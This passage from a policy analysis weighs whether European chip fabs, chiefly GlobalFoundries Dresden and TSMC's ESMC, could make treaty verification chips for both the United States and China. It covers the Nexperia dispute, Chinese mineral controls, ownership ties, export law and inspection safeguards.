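China could pressure a European host without invoking any treaty right. Chinese companies buy a large share of Europe's chips, plants in China package many of them, and Beijing controls exports of several metals that chipmakers use. In October 2025 China blocked exports from a Dutch chipmaker's plant in China, and 24 days later Honda had to halt a car factory in Mexico.

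### How much do European chipmakers sell to China?

Chipmakers assign sales to countries in different ways, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Company | Period | China's share of sales | How the company assigns a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXP | 2024 | About 36% | Place of delivery |
| Infineon | Year to September 2025 | 29%, or 38% with Taiwan | Customer's location |
| X-FAB | 2025 | 12.6% | Customer's billing address |
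| STMicroelectronics | – | No comparable figure | Mostly wide regions, by where it ships or invoices |
| GlobalFoundries | – | No comparable figure | Mostly wide regions, usually by the customer's head office |

When an American phone maker has chips delivered to an assembly plant in Shenzhen, the sale counts as Chinese by place of delivery and American by the buyer's head office. Sales by head office better measure a chipmaker's exposure to a boycott, since Beijing can tell Chinese companies to stop buying from it, while sales by place of delivery better measure its exposure to a stoppage at Chinese customs.

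Greater China's 38% share of sales in Infineon's *Annual Report 2025* overstates Beijing's influence because it includes Taiwan, which also accounted for about two-thirds of the region's growth that year. Mainland China and Hong Kong bought chips worth €4.2 billion. Infineon has little property there for Beijing to seize. Its factories, goodwill and other long-term assets there were worth €143 million, compared with almost €10 billion in the United States.

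China's share of X-FAB's sales may understate how much the company depends on Chinese demand. According to X-FAB's *Annual Report 2025*, customers in Belgium accounted for $379 million of its $870 million in sales, and a single unnamed customer accounted for $377 million. That customer is almost certainly Melexis, a Belgian car-chip designer that sells much of its output in Asia. Chips made from X-FAB's wafers can therefore end up in Chinese cars even though X-FAB records the sale as Belgian. X-FAB also depends far more on this one customer than on all its customers in China.

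STMicroelectronics has ties to China beyond its sales there. It has arranged for the Chinese foundry Hua Hong to make some of its 40 nm microcontrollers in China, and it has a joint venture in Chongqing for power chips. Both help it keep Chinese customers, but Beijing could disrupt either arrangement in a dispute.

### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other simple parts, many of them for cars. Chinese investors bought the business from NXP in 2017, and the Chinese electronics company Wingtech later took full control. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Hamburg and near Manchester but sent about 70% of the resulting chips to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging.

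The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024, but at first this did not restrict Nexperia. In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government that a wider rule was coming, and that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption. Washington issued that rule, the 50% ownership rule, on September 29.

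The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no Dutch government had used in this way before. His order let him block or reverse major decisions at Nexperia for a year while ordinary production continued. Karremans cited serious failings in the company's management and the danger that Europe would lose know-how and production it might need in an emergency. He later said he had evidence that Zhang was moving technology out of Europe. He also denied acting under American pressure, though the timing gave Beijing little reason to believe him.

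On October 1, Nexperia's European managers applied to the Enterprise Chamber, a part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies. They alleged that Zhang had made Nexperia order up to $200 million of wafers from a Shanghai company he controlled, when Nexperia needed no more than $80 million. The court suspended Zhang, put almost all of Wingtech's shares under independent management and appointed an outside director with a deciding vote.

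On October 4 China's commerce ministry forbade Nexperia's Chinese arm and its subcontractors to export finished parts. The parts are cheap, but carmakers must test another supplier's parts before switching to them. Honda stopped its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on October 28 and cut production in the United States and Canada. Bosch reduced working hours at a German plant. By then the Dutch head office had also stopped sending wafers to the Chinese arm's plant in Dongguan, saying that the Chinese arm had not paid for them.

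The dispute eased mainly through talks between Washington and Beijing. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, the White House announced that Nexperia's shipments would resume. China exempted exports for civilian use in early November, and the United States suspended the 50% rule on November 10. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, calling this a gesture of goodwill. But the two halves of Nexperia still weren't working together, and Honda had to pause plants in Japan and China around the New Year because it lacked chips.

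The court case continued because it did not depend on the minister's order. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation of Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended. Wingtech turned to the Chinese courts, and around the end of August a court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan ($300 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related Dutch company, ITEC, as well as Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026)). Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026) described this as new leverage for Wingtech.

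The dispute escalated again in November, when Nexperia demanded $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese companies, alleging that they had built a competing supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejected the claim and accused the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). A Dutch court also granted Nexperia an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

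On November 11 the Enterprise Chamber told Wingtech and related parties to withdraw some of their claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if they refused. Wingtech responded that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reported that Wingtech's shares had by then lost more than 70% of their value that year.

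Nexperia's court-appointed officials plan to ask investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the group, but the officials deny planning to divide the company.

### Could the same thing happen to a treaty fab?

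The quarrel began over a Chinese owner, and none of the likely host fabs has one. Germany blocked the Elmos sale, so it is unlikely to allow one. But Beijing could quarrel with a host over something else, such as Taiwan or sanctions, and use similar methods.

China could stop Nexperia's parts because they passed through Dongguan. Packaging the verification chips in Europe would remove that weakness. The fab's other products might still pass through Chinese plants, so the host would need to look at the whole company's supply chain.

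The host country's other industries are harder to protect than the fab itself. When the Dutch government intervened in a chipmaker, much of the harm fell on carmakers in Germany, Mexico and Japan. Germany would be especially exposed as a host, since Volkswagen sells roughly three in ten of its cars in China. Even if a German fab had no Chinese customers, it would depend on a government that has to consider Volkswagen's sales there.

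China responded to the Dutch order within four days, while the EU's anti-coercion instrument takes months. The United States and China would therefore need a stock of finished chips. At ten million chips a year, a six-month reserve would take about 4,500 wafers, which a large fab could make in a few days. The reserve should be held in both countries, because chips in a German warehouse would be little use if Germany were under pressure not to release them.

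The dispute also showed that a host government can't promise what its courts will do. Karremans could suspend his own order, but he could not tell the Enterprise Chamber to drop its measures. At a treaty fab, a shareholder, creditor or dismissed manager might similarly ask a court to freeze deliveries. The host would need a law that sent disputes over treaty chips to an agreed tribunal and kept deliveries going in the meantime. Its emergency powers would need limits too, because if Germany took control of the fab without warning, even for good reasons, China would probably suspect American involvement, as it did in the Nexperia case.

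### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

Beijing's mineral controls would do much less direct damage to a fab making silicon chips at 22 to 130 nm than to makers of radar, lasers or electric motors.

| Material | Use in such a fab | Chinese export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Almost none, because it is mainly for power, radio and optical chips that are not made of silicon | Licence needed since 2023 |
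| Germanium | Very thin layers in some transistors | Licence needed since 2023 |
| Yttrium | Protective coatings inside etching machines | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| Dysprosium and terbium | Heat-resistant magnets in some motors and pumps | Licence needed since April 2025 |
| Cerium | Polishing wafers flat | Not among the rare earths listed in 2025 |
| Tungsten | Tiny plugs that connect transistors to the wiring | Licence needed for several products since February 2025 |

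Two of the candidates use germanium. GlobalFoundries Dresden uses it in its 22 nm FD-SOI process, which builds low-power transistors on a thin layer of silicon over an insulator. IHP, a German research institute with its own small fab, uses it in fast 130 nm transistors.

The quantities are tiny, however. Suppose a layer 10 nm thick covers a whole 300 mm wafer and a quarter of its atoms are germanium. The layer then holds about 1.5 grams of germanium per cubic centimetre, so the wafer carries

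707 cm² × 0.000001 cm × 1.5 g/cm³ ≈ 0.001 g

The 8,900 wafers needed for ten million verification chips would carry about 9 grams of germanium. Even if 99% of the germanium gas were wasted, a year's production would need less than a kilogram. World output is more than 100 tonnes a year, so a European government could easily store enough germanium for the whole life of an agreement.

Yttrium is harder to stockpile, because the fab uses it in coatings on machine parts. The coatings wear away, and the fab gets new or recoated parts from its machine suppliers, many of them American or Japanese. If those suppliers ran out of yttrium, the fab would later face delays in getting spare parts. Magnets pose a similar problem, though they last much longer. The best protection is probably a stock of finished parts for the machines that make treaty chips.

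The truce between Washington and Beijing covers only some of these controls. China restricted seven rare earths in April 2025, and those rules remain in force. In October it added five more and claimed control over some foreign-made goods containing very small amounts of Chinese rare earths. It suspended the October rules that November as part of the deal between Trump and Xi, and has extended the suspension by two months, to January 10, 2027 (Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026)). The October rules also called for case-by-case decisions on rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, but that provision would not cover a 28 nm verification chip even if the rules returned.

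In December 2024, China separately banned most sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It has suspended that ban until January 27, 2027, but still bars exports of dual-use goods to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The ban never applied to European buyers, though they need licences whether or not it is suspended. If the ban returned, it would most likely affect a European fab through its American suppliers.

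A ban aimed at one company would be more dangerous than these general rules. China showed that it was willing to single out buyers when it barred dual-use exports to 14 European entities in July 2026. A fab on such a list could still get a kilogram of germanium elsewhere, but its suppliers might hesitate to send it parts containing controlled Chinese materials.

### Are cheap Chinese chips weakening European fabs?

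China has been quickly building fabs for older nodes, partly because American export controls keep its foundries from buying the machines needed for the newest nodes. The Chinese foundries SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip compete most directly with European fabs that make chips for outside customers. If they push prices down far enough, a European host might close its line or convert it to other products partway through an agreement.

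In the year to September 2025, Infineon sold more chips, but price cuts cancelled out the gain. The profit margin of its car-chip business, by its own measure, fell from 26.2% to 20.7%, mainly because of underused plants and lower prices. Infineon did not attribute these problems to Chinese rivals. It described customers using up their stocks, uncertainty over tariffs and unfavourable exchange rates.

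The following year, Infineon's revenue rose 12% to a record €16.4 billion and its profit rose 49% to €1.51 billion, according to trend.at's *Infineon mit Rekordquartal und optimistischem Ausblick* (2026). In August Infineon (2026) told analysts that a shortage of car-grade chips in China was creating opportunities for the company. It had also won new orders there, including from Xiaomi. These results suggest that Chinese competition has not yet left the company short of money. They do not rule out a Chinese threat to older silicon lines, because much of Infineon's growth came from chips that supply power to data centres.

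X-FAB's total sales also grew in 2025, by 7%, and its sales to China rose almost as fast. It could less easily withstand a price war, though, because it had $480 million of loans and leases at the end of the year and only $194 million in cash. About $292 million of that debt was due in 2026, although X-FAB expected to refinance or extend much of it.

Treaty work would bring in too little revenue to save a failing fab. An order of 8,900 wafers a year would be worth about $27 million, assuming a price of $3,000 per finished 28 nm wafer. Infineon's sales to mainland China and Hong Kong are more than 150 times as large. The US and Chinese governments would therefore have to pay separately to keep the line open, or order enough chips before it closed. The fee need not be large by their standards, but a fab's owner would want it in the contract from the start.

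### Does dependence on China make a host more reliable?

A host's dependence on Chinese sales gives Beijing some assurance. German ministers considering whether to refuse an export licence for verification chips would know that China could retaliate against Infineon and Volkswagen. Beijing has restricted a foreign chipmaker's sales before, barring operators of critical infrastructure in May 2023 from buying chips from the American company Micron. Micron estimated that about half its sales to companies based in China were at risk.

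But the threat is limited because a broad boycott would also hurt Chinese carmakers, which need many of the European chips they buy, especially when domestic ones are scarce. As Chinese suppliers improve, a boycott would hurt China less, but European companies would also have fewer Chinese sales left to lose.

Washington can also make a bigger threat than Beijing, since it can withhold the parts and servicing that a fab's machines need. Infineon has about half its long-term assets in the United States. Chinese pressure might overcome hesitation in Berlin, but it would probably not make a fab defy a clear American order. Beijing should therefore not accept market access as a substitute for early deliveries and a stockpile.

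American officials would see the same dependence as a weakness, and the Nexperia case partly supports that view. The Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks, while carmakers were still struggling to get parts. But it had been willing to act against a Chinese owner, and it suspended the order only after exports had begun to resume. The outcome shows that China can push a European government to compromise, which is well short of making it do whatever Beijing asks.

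Beijing's potential gains from such pressure matter more than whether it could apply any. Threatening carmakers would be a poor way to get a trojan into a chip, because inserting one requires secrecy and the help of particular people inside the fab. Such threats would be better suited to delaying American deliveries or restricting American inspectors, and might also persuade a host to keep quiet about a suspicious fault. American inspectors would therefore need to be able to report their findings directly to Washington, without German approval.

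The agreement could also tie the two countries' deliveries together, so that the fab shipped equal batches to each on the same day or shipped nothing. Neither China nor the United States could then stop the other's deliveries without losing its own. This would work only while both wanted the chips. A government that had decided to obstruct verification might welcome a halt to all deliveries, so each side would still need its own reserve of chips.

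## Could GlobalFoundries Dresden serve both sides under American ownership?

GlobalFoundries Dresden already makes very large numbers of chips for outside customers at the nodes a verification chip would probably need. Its weakness is political, because GlobalFoundries has its head office in Malta, New York, makes chips for the US defence department and has the US government as a shareholder. Chinese officials who remember Crypto AG would ask whether such a company could keep American agencies out of a chip meant for Chinese data centres.

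### What Dresden can make

The American processor company AMD built the fab and in 2009 split off its factories, with money from Abu Dhabi, to form GlobalFoundries. The site now has about 3,000 employees and can process up to 950,000 wafers a year, depending on the mix of products, according to Design & Reuse's *GlobalFoundries marks Dresden expansion milestone, announces next-generation platform for Physical AI*. The 8,900 wafers needed for ten million verification chips would use less than 1% of that capacity, or three to four days' output.

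A €1.1 billion expansion should raise capacity above one million wafers a year by the end of 2028. GlobalFoundries celebrated the topping-out of the new building on October 9, 2026. Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries tops out Dresden expansion* (2026) puts the increase at about 5% or more, and even 5% is more than five times what the verification chips would need. The fab might still have no room at short notice. *GlobalFoundries to run two Japan-funded fabs as US stake rises to 7%* (Dina, 2026) reports that Tim Breen, the chief executive, said in October that the whole industry was in short supply, so the two governments would do well to reserve their wafers early.

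Dresden's best-known process is 22 nm FD-SOI, which GlobalFoundries sells as 22FDX. It would suit a signing chip or a modest guarantee processor because it uses little power and offers optional magnetic memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. The fab also offers 28 nm and older processes.

A traffic recorder is harder, although the hashing circuits would fit easily. A simple circuit for SHA-256, the usual American hash function, takes about 64 clock cycles to process 512 bits, or 8 bits per cycle. At 500 MHz that is 4 gigabits a second. A 100-gigabit link would therefore need 25 such circuits working in parallel on different packets, and an 800-gigabit link would need 200. Even 200 should fit into a few square millimetres at 22 nm.

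The main difficulty is receiving the signal. Older 100-gigabit links split their traffic into four lanes of 25 gigabits a second, which a 22 nm chip can handle. The newest links carry 100 or 200 gigabits a second per lane, and chipmakers usually build receivers for them at much finer nodes. A Dresden recorder could sit behind a separate receiver chip that slowed the lanes down, but the two states would then have to trust that chip too, or at least check that it passed on everything it received.

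FDX Fusion, the planned successor to 22FDX, might help. GlobalFoundries intends to develop and make it in Dresden, with "7nm-like" digital performance and built-in memory. But the company has announced no production date, and it wants to develop the process through a European subsidy programme that still needs the German government's approval. In 2016 it announced a different successor to 22FDX, a 12 nm process that appears never to have reached volume production. A first verification chip should therefore use a process that Dresden already runs.

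Inspectors might prefer 28 nm to 22FDX. Puschner and colleagues' microscope test went only as small as 28 nm, so the success rate may differ on 22FDX. FD-SOI also gives a dishonest insider another place to hide a change. Regions of treated silicon lie beneath the insulating layer, and the voltage on them affects how easily the transistors above switch on. An insider who altered the treatment could perhaps weaken a random-number generator without changing the shape of any cell. American and Chinese engineers would want to run their own blind test on 22FDX before choosing it.

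### The Qualinx chip

In June 2026 GlobalFoundries and Qualinx, a chip designer in the Dutch city of Delft, announced a production flow in which no sensitive design data or physical materials leave Europe. GlobalFoundries receives the design, prepares the masks and makes the wafers within the EU, whereas customers normally have little control over where a foundry handles their files. The first product is a satellite-navigation chip for secure positioning and timing, made on the 22FDX family of processes.

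The two companies called the flow "end-to-end", but it is not yet complete. GlobalFoundries aims to automate it by the end of 2026 and offer it to regular customers from 2027. It does not plan to bring in European mask makers and packaging and test companies routinely until then.

| Step | The Qualinx chip | What a verification chip would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Design intake | In the EU | American and Chinese access to the same files |
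| Mask making | In the EU, by a maker the companies did not name | Joint comparison with the design, then seals |
| Mask materials | Origin not stated | A reserve, since Japanese firms dominate the supply |
| Wafer processing | Dresden | A joint count of wafers |
| Testing and packaging | European partners to join from 2027 | Joint supervision, or samples drawn afterwards |
| Key loading | Not mentioned | A register that both states sign |

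The gap at the end of the production flow matters most, because an insider could tamper with the chips during testing or packaging. In 2023 GlobalFoundries agreed to move its Dresden equipment for wafer testing and the first packaging steps to a plant in Porto, Portugal, owned by the American company Amkor. Sending the chips there would keep them in the EU, but Beijing would have a second American company to worry about. Testers in Porto could not steal the chips' keys if the chips generated their own keys only after packaging.

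The missing information about mask materials is less serious. A blank mask carries no pattern and its supplier has not seen the chip design, so the supplier could hardly plant a trojan. It could stop deliveries, but a verification programme would need few masks and could store spare blanks.

GlobalFoundries is also working with Deutsche Telekom on ways to keep production data on European networks and in European data centres, from design to testing. This could be the most useful part of the scheme for a treaty. If the company's American offices had no access to the mask files or the test programs, an American agency would have to recruit someone in Europe or break into the systems there. But GlobalFoundries would have to prove that it had closed off that access, and at present it promises European customers only that their data will stay in Europe.

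GlobalFoundries designed the flow for defence, aerospace and critical infrastructure customers, who want fewer foreigners near their chips and would probably object to Chinese inspectors in the building. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has certified the Dresden site for making security chips, which means that auditors have checked how it guards wafers and masks. That would reassure a bank, but Beijing may trust it less because the office grew out of the cipher branch of the BND, the intelligence agency that once co-owned Crypto.

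### Who controls the company?

Abu Dhabi formally controls GlobalFoundries through its investment fund, Mubadala, which held 72.82% of the shares on June 30, 2026, according to the fund's *Schedule 13G* (2026). The fund can nominate most of the directors while it holds more than half the shares, according to *Mubadala*, an online summary of the company's filings. But the fund has been selling shares. It held 77% at the end of March, according to EnterpriseAM's *Mubadala capitalizes on US stock rally with USD 1.9 bn GlobalFoundries sale*. Another buyer could therefore gain control during the life of an agreement.

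The US government's holding is small but growing fast. Quantum Zeitgeist's *GlobalFoundries to Receive $375M to Build Quantum Manufacturing* reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department negotiated a stake of about 1% alongside support for quantum chips. By October, Breen put the stake at 3% and said a new agreement would raise it to 7%. If the company issues new shares for that agreement, Mubadala's holding will fall to about 70%.

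The department that will own seven per cent of GlobalFoundries cannot outvote Mubadala, but it also decides whether the company may send verification chips to Huawei. A Chinese official could find that uncomfortable without believing in a secret plot.

The US government has other ties to GlobalFoundries. *GlobalFoundries (New York)*, from the US standards agency NIST, lists up to $1.587 billion in grants for the company's factories in New York and Vermont. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries* (2026) reports that a further award of up to $375 million for quantum technology became final in September. Japan will spend up to $21 billion on two more fabs in Malta, New York, under its trade deal with the United States. The US government and Japanese interests will own those fabs, and GlobalFoundries will run them and collect fees for at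 least 20 years.

Germany is also subsidizing the company's Dresden expansion, with €495 million in state aid that the European Commission approved in December 2025. This gives Berlin some influence over the site, but Washington has given the company several times as much and has more ways to punish it for refusing.

As far as is publicly known, GlobalFoundries does all its defence work in the United States. Its New York and Vermont fabs both have trusted-supplier accreditation, according to Semiconductor Digest, and in 2023 the defence department gave the company a ten-year contract worth up to $3.1 billion. Dresden cannot get the facility clearance that accreditation requires. American rules require the company to keep its Emirati owner away from classified work, so it knows how to keep part of its business separate. It could use similar methods to keep its American managers away from a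 treaty chip, though no government has yet asked it to.

### What could Washington order Dresden to do?

Much of America's power over the Dresden fab comes from its export rules and machine suppliers, and would be about the same if the fab were German-owned. American ownership adds a head office that the US government can give orders to directly.

The legal structure of the Dresden fab makes this easier. The operating company, GlobalFoundries Dresden Module One LLC & Co. KG, is a German limited partnership whose general partner, an American limited liability company, manages the business. Export rules on "US persons" therefore bind the company that manages the fab, as well as any American citizens who work there. The rules would not currently stop it from making a 28 nm chip for a civilian data centre in China, but the department could tighten them without regulating German companies as such.

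An American court could also demand documents, since courts generally expect a parent company to produce records it controls, even when a foreign subsidiary keeps them. Test reports, customer correspondence and perhaps mask files could reach the US government this way. A published design would contain few secrets, but a report of a weakness in the chip could be valuable to an intelligence agency that received it before anyone had fixed the fault.

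Washington's legal power to order the company to plant a trojan is much less clear. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court ruled on how far such orders can go. The Defense Production Act lets the president move military orders to the front of a factory's queue, but only in the United States.

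Beijing would worry more about a quiet request from Washington than a formal order. Crypto AG's owners rigged its cipher machines without needing a law to compel it. GlobalFoundries depends on Washington for contracts, grants and licences, and a few cooperative employees would be enough to make a small change to a chip. There is no evidence that the company has tampered with chips in Dresden, or that anyone has asked it to.

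### What could German law resist?

German law protects better against open foreign pressure than against secret tampering, but its protection against both is limited. Germany's foreign trade rules forbid companies in the country to declare that they will take part in a boycott of another state. A Dresden manager who signed an American form promising not to supply China could break that rule. But the rule covers only the declaration, so the manager could still refuse a Chinese order without signing anything. The rule also makes exceptions for sanctions that Germany or the EU has also imposed, and it may not apply to a ban on particular companies such as Huawei.

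Anyone who secretly altered the chip might be guilty of fraud or computer sabotage. Germany's law against working for foreign intelligence services is less certain to apply, because it covers activity directed against Germany, and prosecutors would have to show that sabotaging a chip for China was such an activity. A law implementing the treaty could avoid this problem by making it a crime to tamper with a verification chip on behalf of any government, including Germany's.

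Germany could also take temporary control of the fab. In 2022 it put the German businesses of the Russian energy companies Gazprom and Rosneft under a state trustee. It first used its general foreign trade law for Gazprom's business, then relied on an energy law that does not cover chipmakers. A lasting trusteeship in Dresden would probably need new legislation. Taking over an American company's factory would also cause a crisis with Washington before it helped China.

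Even after a successful takeover, American law would still affect the fab. Rosneft's German refineries had been under German control for three years when the United States sanctioned the company in October 2025, but Berlin still had to obtain an American exemption so that banks and suppliers would keep dealing with them. A trustee could take control of the Dresden fab, but it would still depend on machines from two American companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research.

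### Chinese customers and 74 unlawful shipments

The US Commerce Department's export-control agency has already fined GlobalFoundries $500,000 for unlicensed shipments to China (BIS, 2024). Between February 2021 and October 2022, the company sent 74 shipments of wafers, worth about $17.1 million, to SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company tied to the Chinese foundry SMIC. SJ Semiconductor was on the Entity List, so GlobalFoundries needed a licence for these shipments and did not have one.

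The cause was a clerical mistake. A Chinese customer had asked GlobalFoundries to send its wafers straight to SJ Semiconductor for packaging, which is common practice. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2024) explains that someone entered the customer, instead of the packaging company, as the recipient. The screening software therefore didn't check SJ Semiconductor's name, even though it appeared in the address field. For a second customer, staff had entered the details correctly, and the software blocked the wafers until the customer obtained a licence. GlobalFoundries later applied for its own licence on that customer's behalf, which took effect about nine weeks after the application.

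The case reveals little about Dresden's own conduct, since the 5,697 wafers were shipped from the United States. It does show that an ordinary chip can come under American export controls because of the plant chosen to package it. The wafers were subject to only light restrictions, or none beyond the general rules, but needed a licence because of the packaging plant they were going to. If China asked to package its share of the verification chips at home, the choice of plant could stop the delivery.

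The small fine also shows what the company gains by cooperating with Washington. The law allowed a penalty of at least $34 million, twice the value of the goods. BIS reduced it sharply because GlobalFoundries reported the shipments itself and helped the investigation. In February 2026 Applied Materials had to pay over $252 million, the legal maximum, for 56 unlawful shipments of machines to SMIC from outside the United States, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). After that, a manager in Dresden would be unlikely to ship an order to China if its legality were in doubt.

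Despite this, GlobalFoundries still does business in China. In 2017 it announced a large fab in Chengdu, planned with the city government, that would make 22FDX chips, but it abandoned the project before production began. In 2025 it tried a cheaper approach, agreeing to let a Chinese foundry use some of its processes for car chips so that Chinese customers could buy from a local supplier. These processes are older, and 22FDX does not appear to be among them.

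The 2025 arrangement might help with verification, because engineers could directly compare microscope images of chips from Dresden and the Chinese foundry if both fabs used the same process and cell library. The two states could then install the chips in pairs, one from each fab. This is a possibility for later, since the process might well be too old for anything beyond a signing chip and Washington would have to allow the transfer.

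### How Washington and Beijing might judge the fab

American officials would have several reasons to accept the Dresden plant. GlobalFoundries already follows American security rules in the United States, and the US government could punish it for breaking its word. American officials have also accepted Mubadala as the owner of plants that make secret military chips, so they could hardly object to its ownership in Dresden. Their main objection would be to the Chinese inspectors, especially if those inspectors could learn anything about defence chips passing through the same machines. With packaging in Europe and a joint random draw of samples, the United States would probably accept Dresden for a third party's computers and might eventually accept it for guarantee processors.

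Beijing would probably reject Dresden as the only supplier, mainly because of the risk of tampering. The American head office can choose Dresden's managers, send engineers there and set up its computer systems. Chinese officials would have to assume that American intelligence could infiltrate the factory more easily than one with no American parent company.

Mubadala's majority stake gives China only weak protection against American interference. Abu Dhabi has good relations with China and no obvious reason to help rig a chip. But it depends on the United States for advanced AI processors and much of its defence, so Beijing could not count on it to resist American pressure. Company directors also don't usually know how individual masks are handled, so they could miss tampering.

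Chinese officials might still accept a smaller role for Dresden, in which each of its chips is paired with one from a fab without an American owner. To guard against leaks, the chips would have to receive only hashes, or Chinese equipment would have to check everything they sent out.

### Would a separate line, joint inspectors or a trustee help most?

A separate production line would be the least practical change. A modern fab needs dozens of kinds of machine, some costing tens of millions of dollars, and a line for 8,900 wafers a year would leave most of them idle. The treaty wafers could instead pass through the shared machines in a few supervised batches. Fabs move 300 mm wafers in closed carriers that hold 25 each, so a year's order would fill 356 carriers. Inspectors could seal and count the carriers without walking among other customers' wafers, but they could not see what happened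 inside each machine.

A European trustee would help more as the factory's customer than as its owner. A foundry's finished wafers normally belong to the customer, who tells the foundry where to send them. A small European body whose directors both countries had approved could order the verification chips, own the masks and decide when to ship. GlobalFoundries would not have to sell the factory, and a change in its shareholders would not affect who owns the chips already made. The trustee would still need American permission for some deliveries, so it should send each batch to both countries soon after production.

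Joint inspectors would matter most, because American ownership increases the fear of tampering, which they address. They should watch the masks from the final design check until the last wafer is finished, and each state should be free to test chips in its own laboratories. China would also need evidence that the American head office could not reach the treaty files. Safeguards could include separate computers in Dresden, access logs that both states could read, and a rule that a second person must approve any change to a mask file or test program.

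Those measures would cost little compared with a new fab, and GlobalFoundries could try them before there was a treaty. It could run one batch of an open signing chip through Dresden, invite American and Chinese engineers to supervise it, and let both countries take chips home to examine. The trial would show whether European defence customers would tolerate Chinese visitors. This is hard to judge from the outside, and their refusal alone could rule out the fab.

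## Does TSMC's majority stake rule out ESMC?

TSMC's stake probably rules out ESMC as China's only supplier of verification chips, but probably not as one of two suppliers. The European Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (ESMC) is a foundry under construction in Dresden, where the GlobalFoundries plant is also located. ESMC has no American parent. Its majority owner is TSMC, the world's largest foundry, which is based in Taiwan. Beijing claims Taiwan as Chinese territory.

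### A factory still waiting for its machines

TSMC owns 70% of ESMC, and Bosch, Infineon and NXP own 10% each. When the four companies announced the project, TSMC (2023) expected it to cost more than €10 billion and produce 40,000 300 mm wafers a month. Germany is providing up to €5 billion. Ten million verification chips would need 8,900 wafers, less than 2% of the factory's annual capacity.

ESMC held its topping-out ceremony on September 14, 2026. Its president said the work was on schedule and within budget, according to Focus Taiwan's *Construction of TSMC fab in Germany on track* (2026). The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN reported that the first machines should arrive in the second half of 2027, with production starting at the end of that year and reaching full capacity by 2029. ESMC is therefore unlikely to deliver treaty chips before 2028, though this may not matter much because nobody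 has finished designing one.

Because ESMC is starting late, it could still set aside a locked store for treaty masks and a room where inspectors count wafer carriers. The inspectors could also record each machine as it arrived. At GlobalFoundries, inspectors would have to fit into a factory that is already running.

ESMC plans two families of processes. The choice between them affects both speed and legal restrictions, because American and Taiwanese rules become stricter at finer nodes.

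| | 28/22 nm | 16/12 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | Flat | FinFETs, in which current flows through a raised fin |
| Receivers for network links | 25 gigabits a second per lane is routine | 50 is routine, and some designs have reached 100 |
| Blind microscope tests described earlier | Good results at 28 nm, none at 22 nm | None |
| American export rules | No special presumption | The fab must show that the chip is not a restricted AI processor |
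| Taiwan's list of protected technologies | Production not covered | Production at 14 nm and below covered |

A signing chip should use 28 nm, where inspection works best and the rules are lightest. The choice is harder for a traffic recorder, because at 16 nm it could receive faster links without a separate receiver chip, which the two states would also have to check. TSMC's *ESMC Breaks Ground on Dresden Fab* (2024) calls the plant the first EU foundry able to make FinFETs for outside customers, so ESMC looks like the best technical fit for a recorder among European foundries.

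TSMC also makes 28 nm and 16 nm chips in Nanjing and plans similar processes at Kumamoto in Japan. If Dresden stopped production, Kumamoto could probably start making the chip with much less work than a rival foundry would need. But a fault that TSMC had deliberately introduced could move with the design.

### What did Germany get for €5 billion?

The conditions attached to the aid mostly suit a treaty programme. ESMC must accept orders from any customer, not just its owners, according to the European Commission's *Commission approves €5 billion German State aid measure to support ESMC* (2024). A European trustee of the kind suggested for GlobalFoundries could therefore order the chips like any other customer. ESMC must also give European universities and small companies special access to its production, which a university could use to make a trial batch of an open signing chip before any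 government had committed itself.

None of this reserves capacity for a treaty. Germany justified the aid by citing demand from carmakers and industrial companies, and ESMC has agreed to put priority orders first in a crisis, as the Chips Act provides. A German minister would struggle to justify sending subsidised wafers to Chinese data centres while Volkswagen waited for parts. The trustee could avoid this conflict by ordering a year's supply in advance.

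ESMC also promised to share unexpectedly high profits with Germany and to help prepare the next generation of chip technology in the EU. These promises give Germany a lasting interest in the company but no say over individual orders. Germany and ESMC signed their aid agreement in December 2024, so Germany would now need the company's consent to add terms on inspectors or treaty deliveries. If ESMC wanted more aid to expand, Germany could ask for those terms in return.

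### Who would run the fab?

TSMC will operate the plant and is supplying the processes, which gives it more control than its shares alone would. ESMC is a GmbH, a German limited company. Unless its articles say otherwise, owners with a simple majority of the votes can give its managers binding instructions. Changing the articles takes three-quarters of the votes cast. TSMC would have 80% with one partner's support, so the three European companies can block a change only if they all vote against it. Their contract with TSMC may give them further vetoes.

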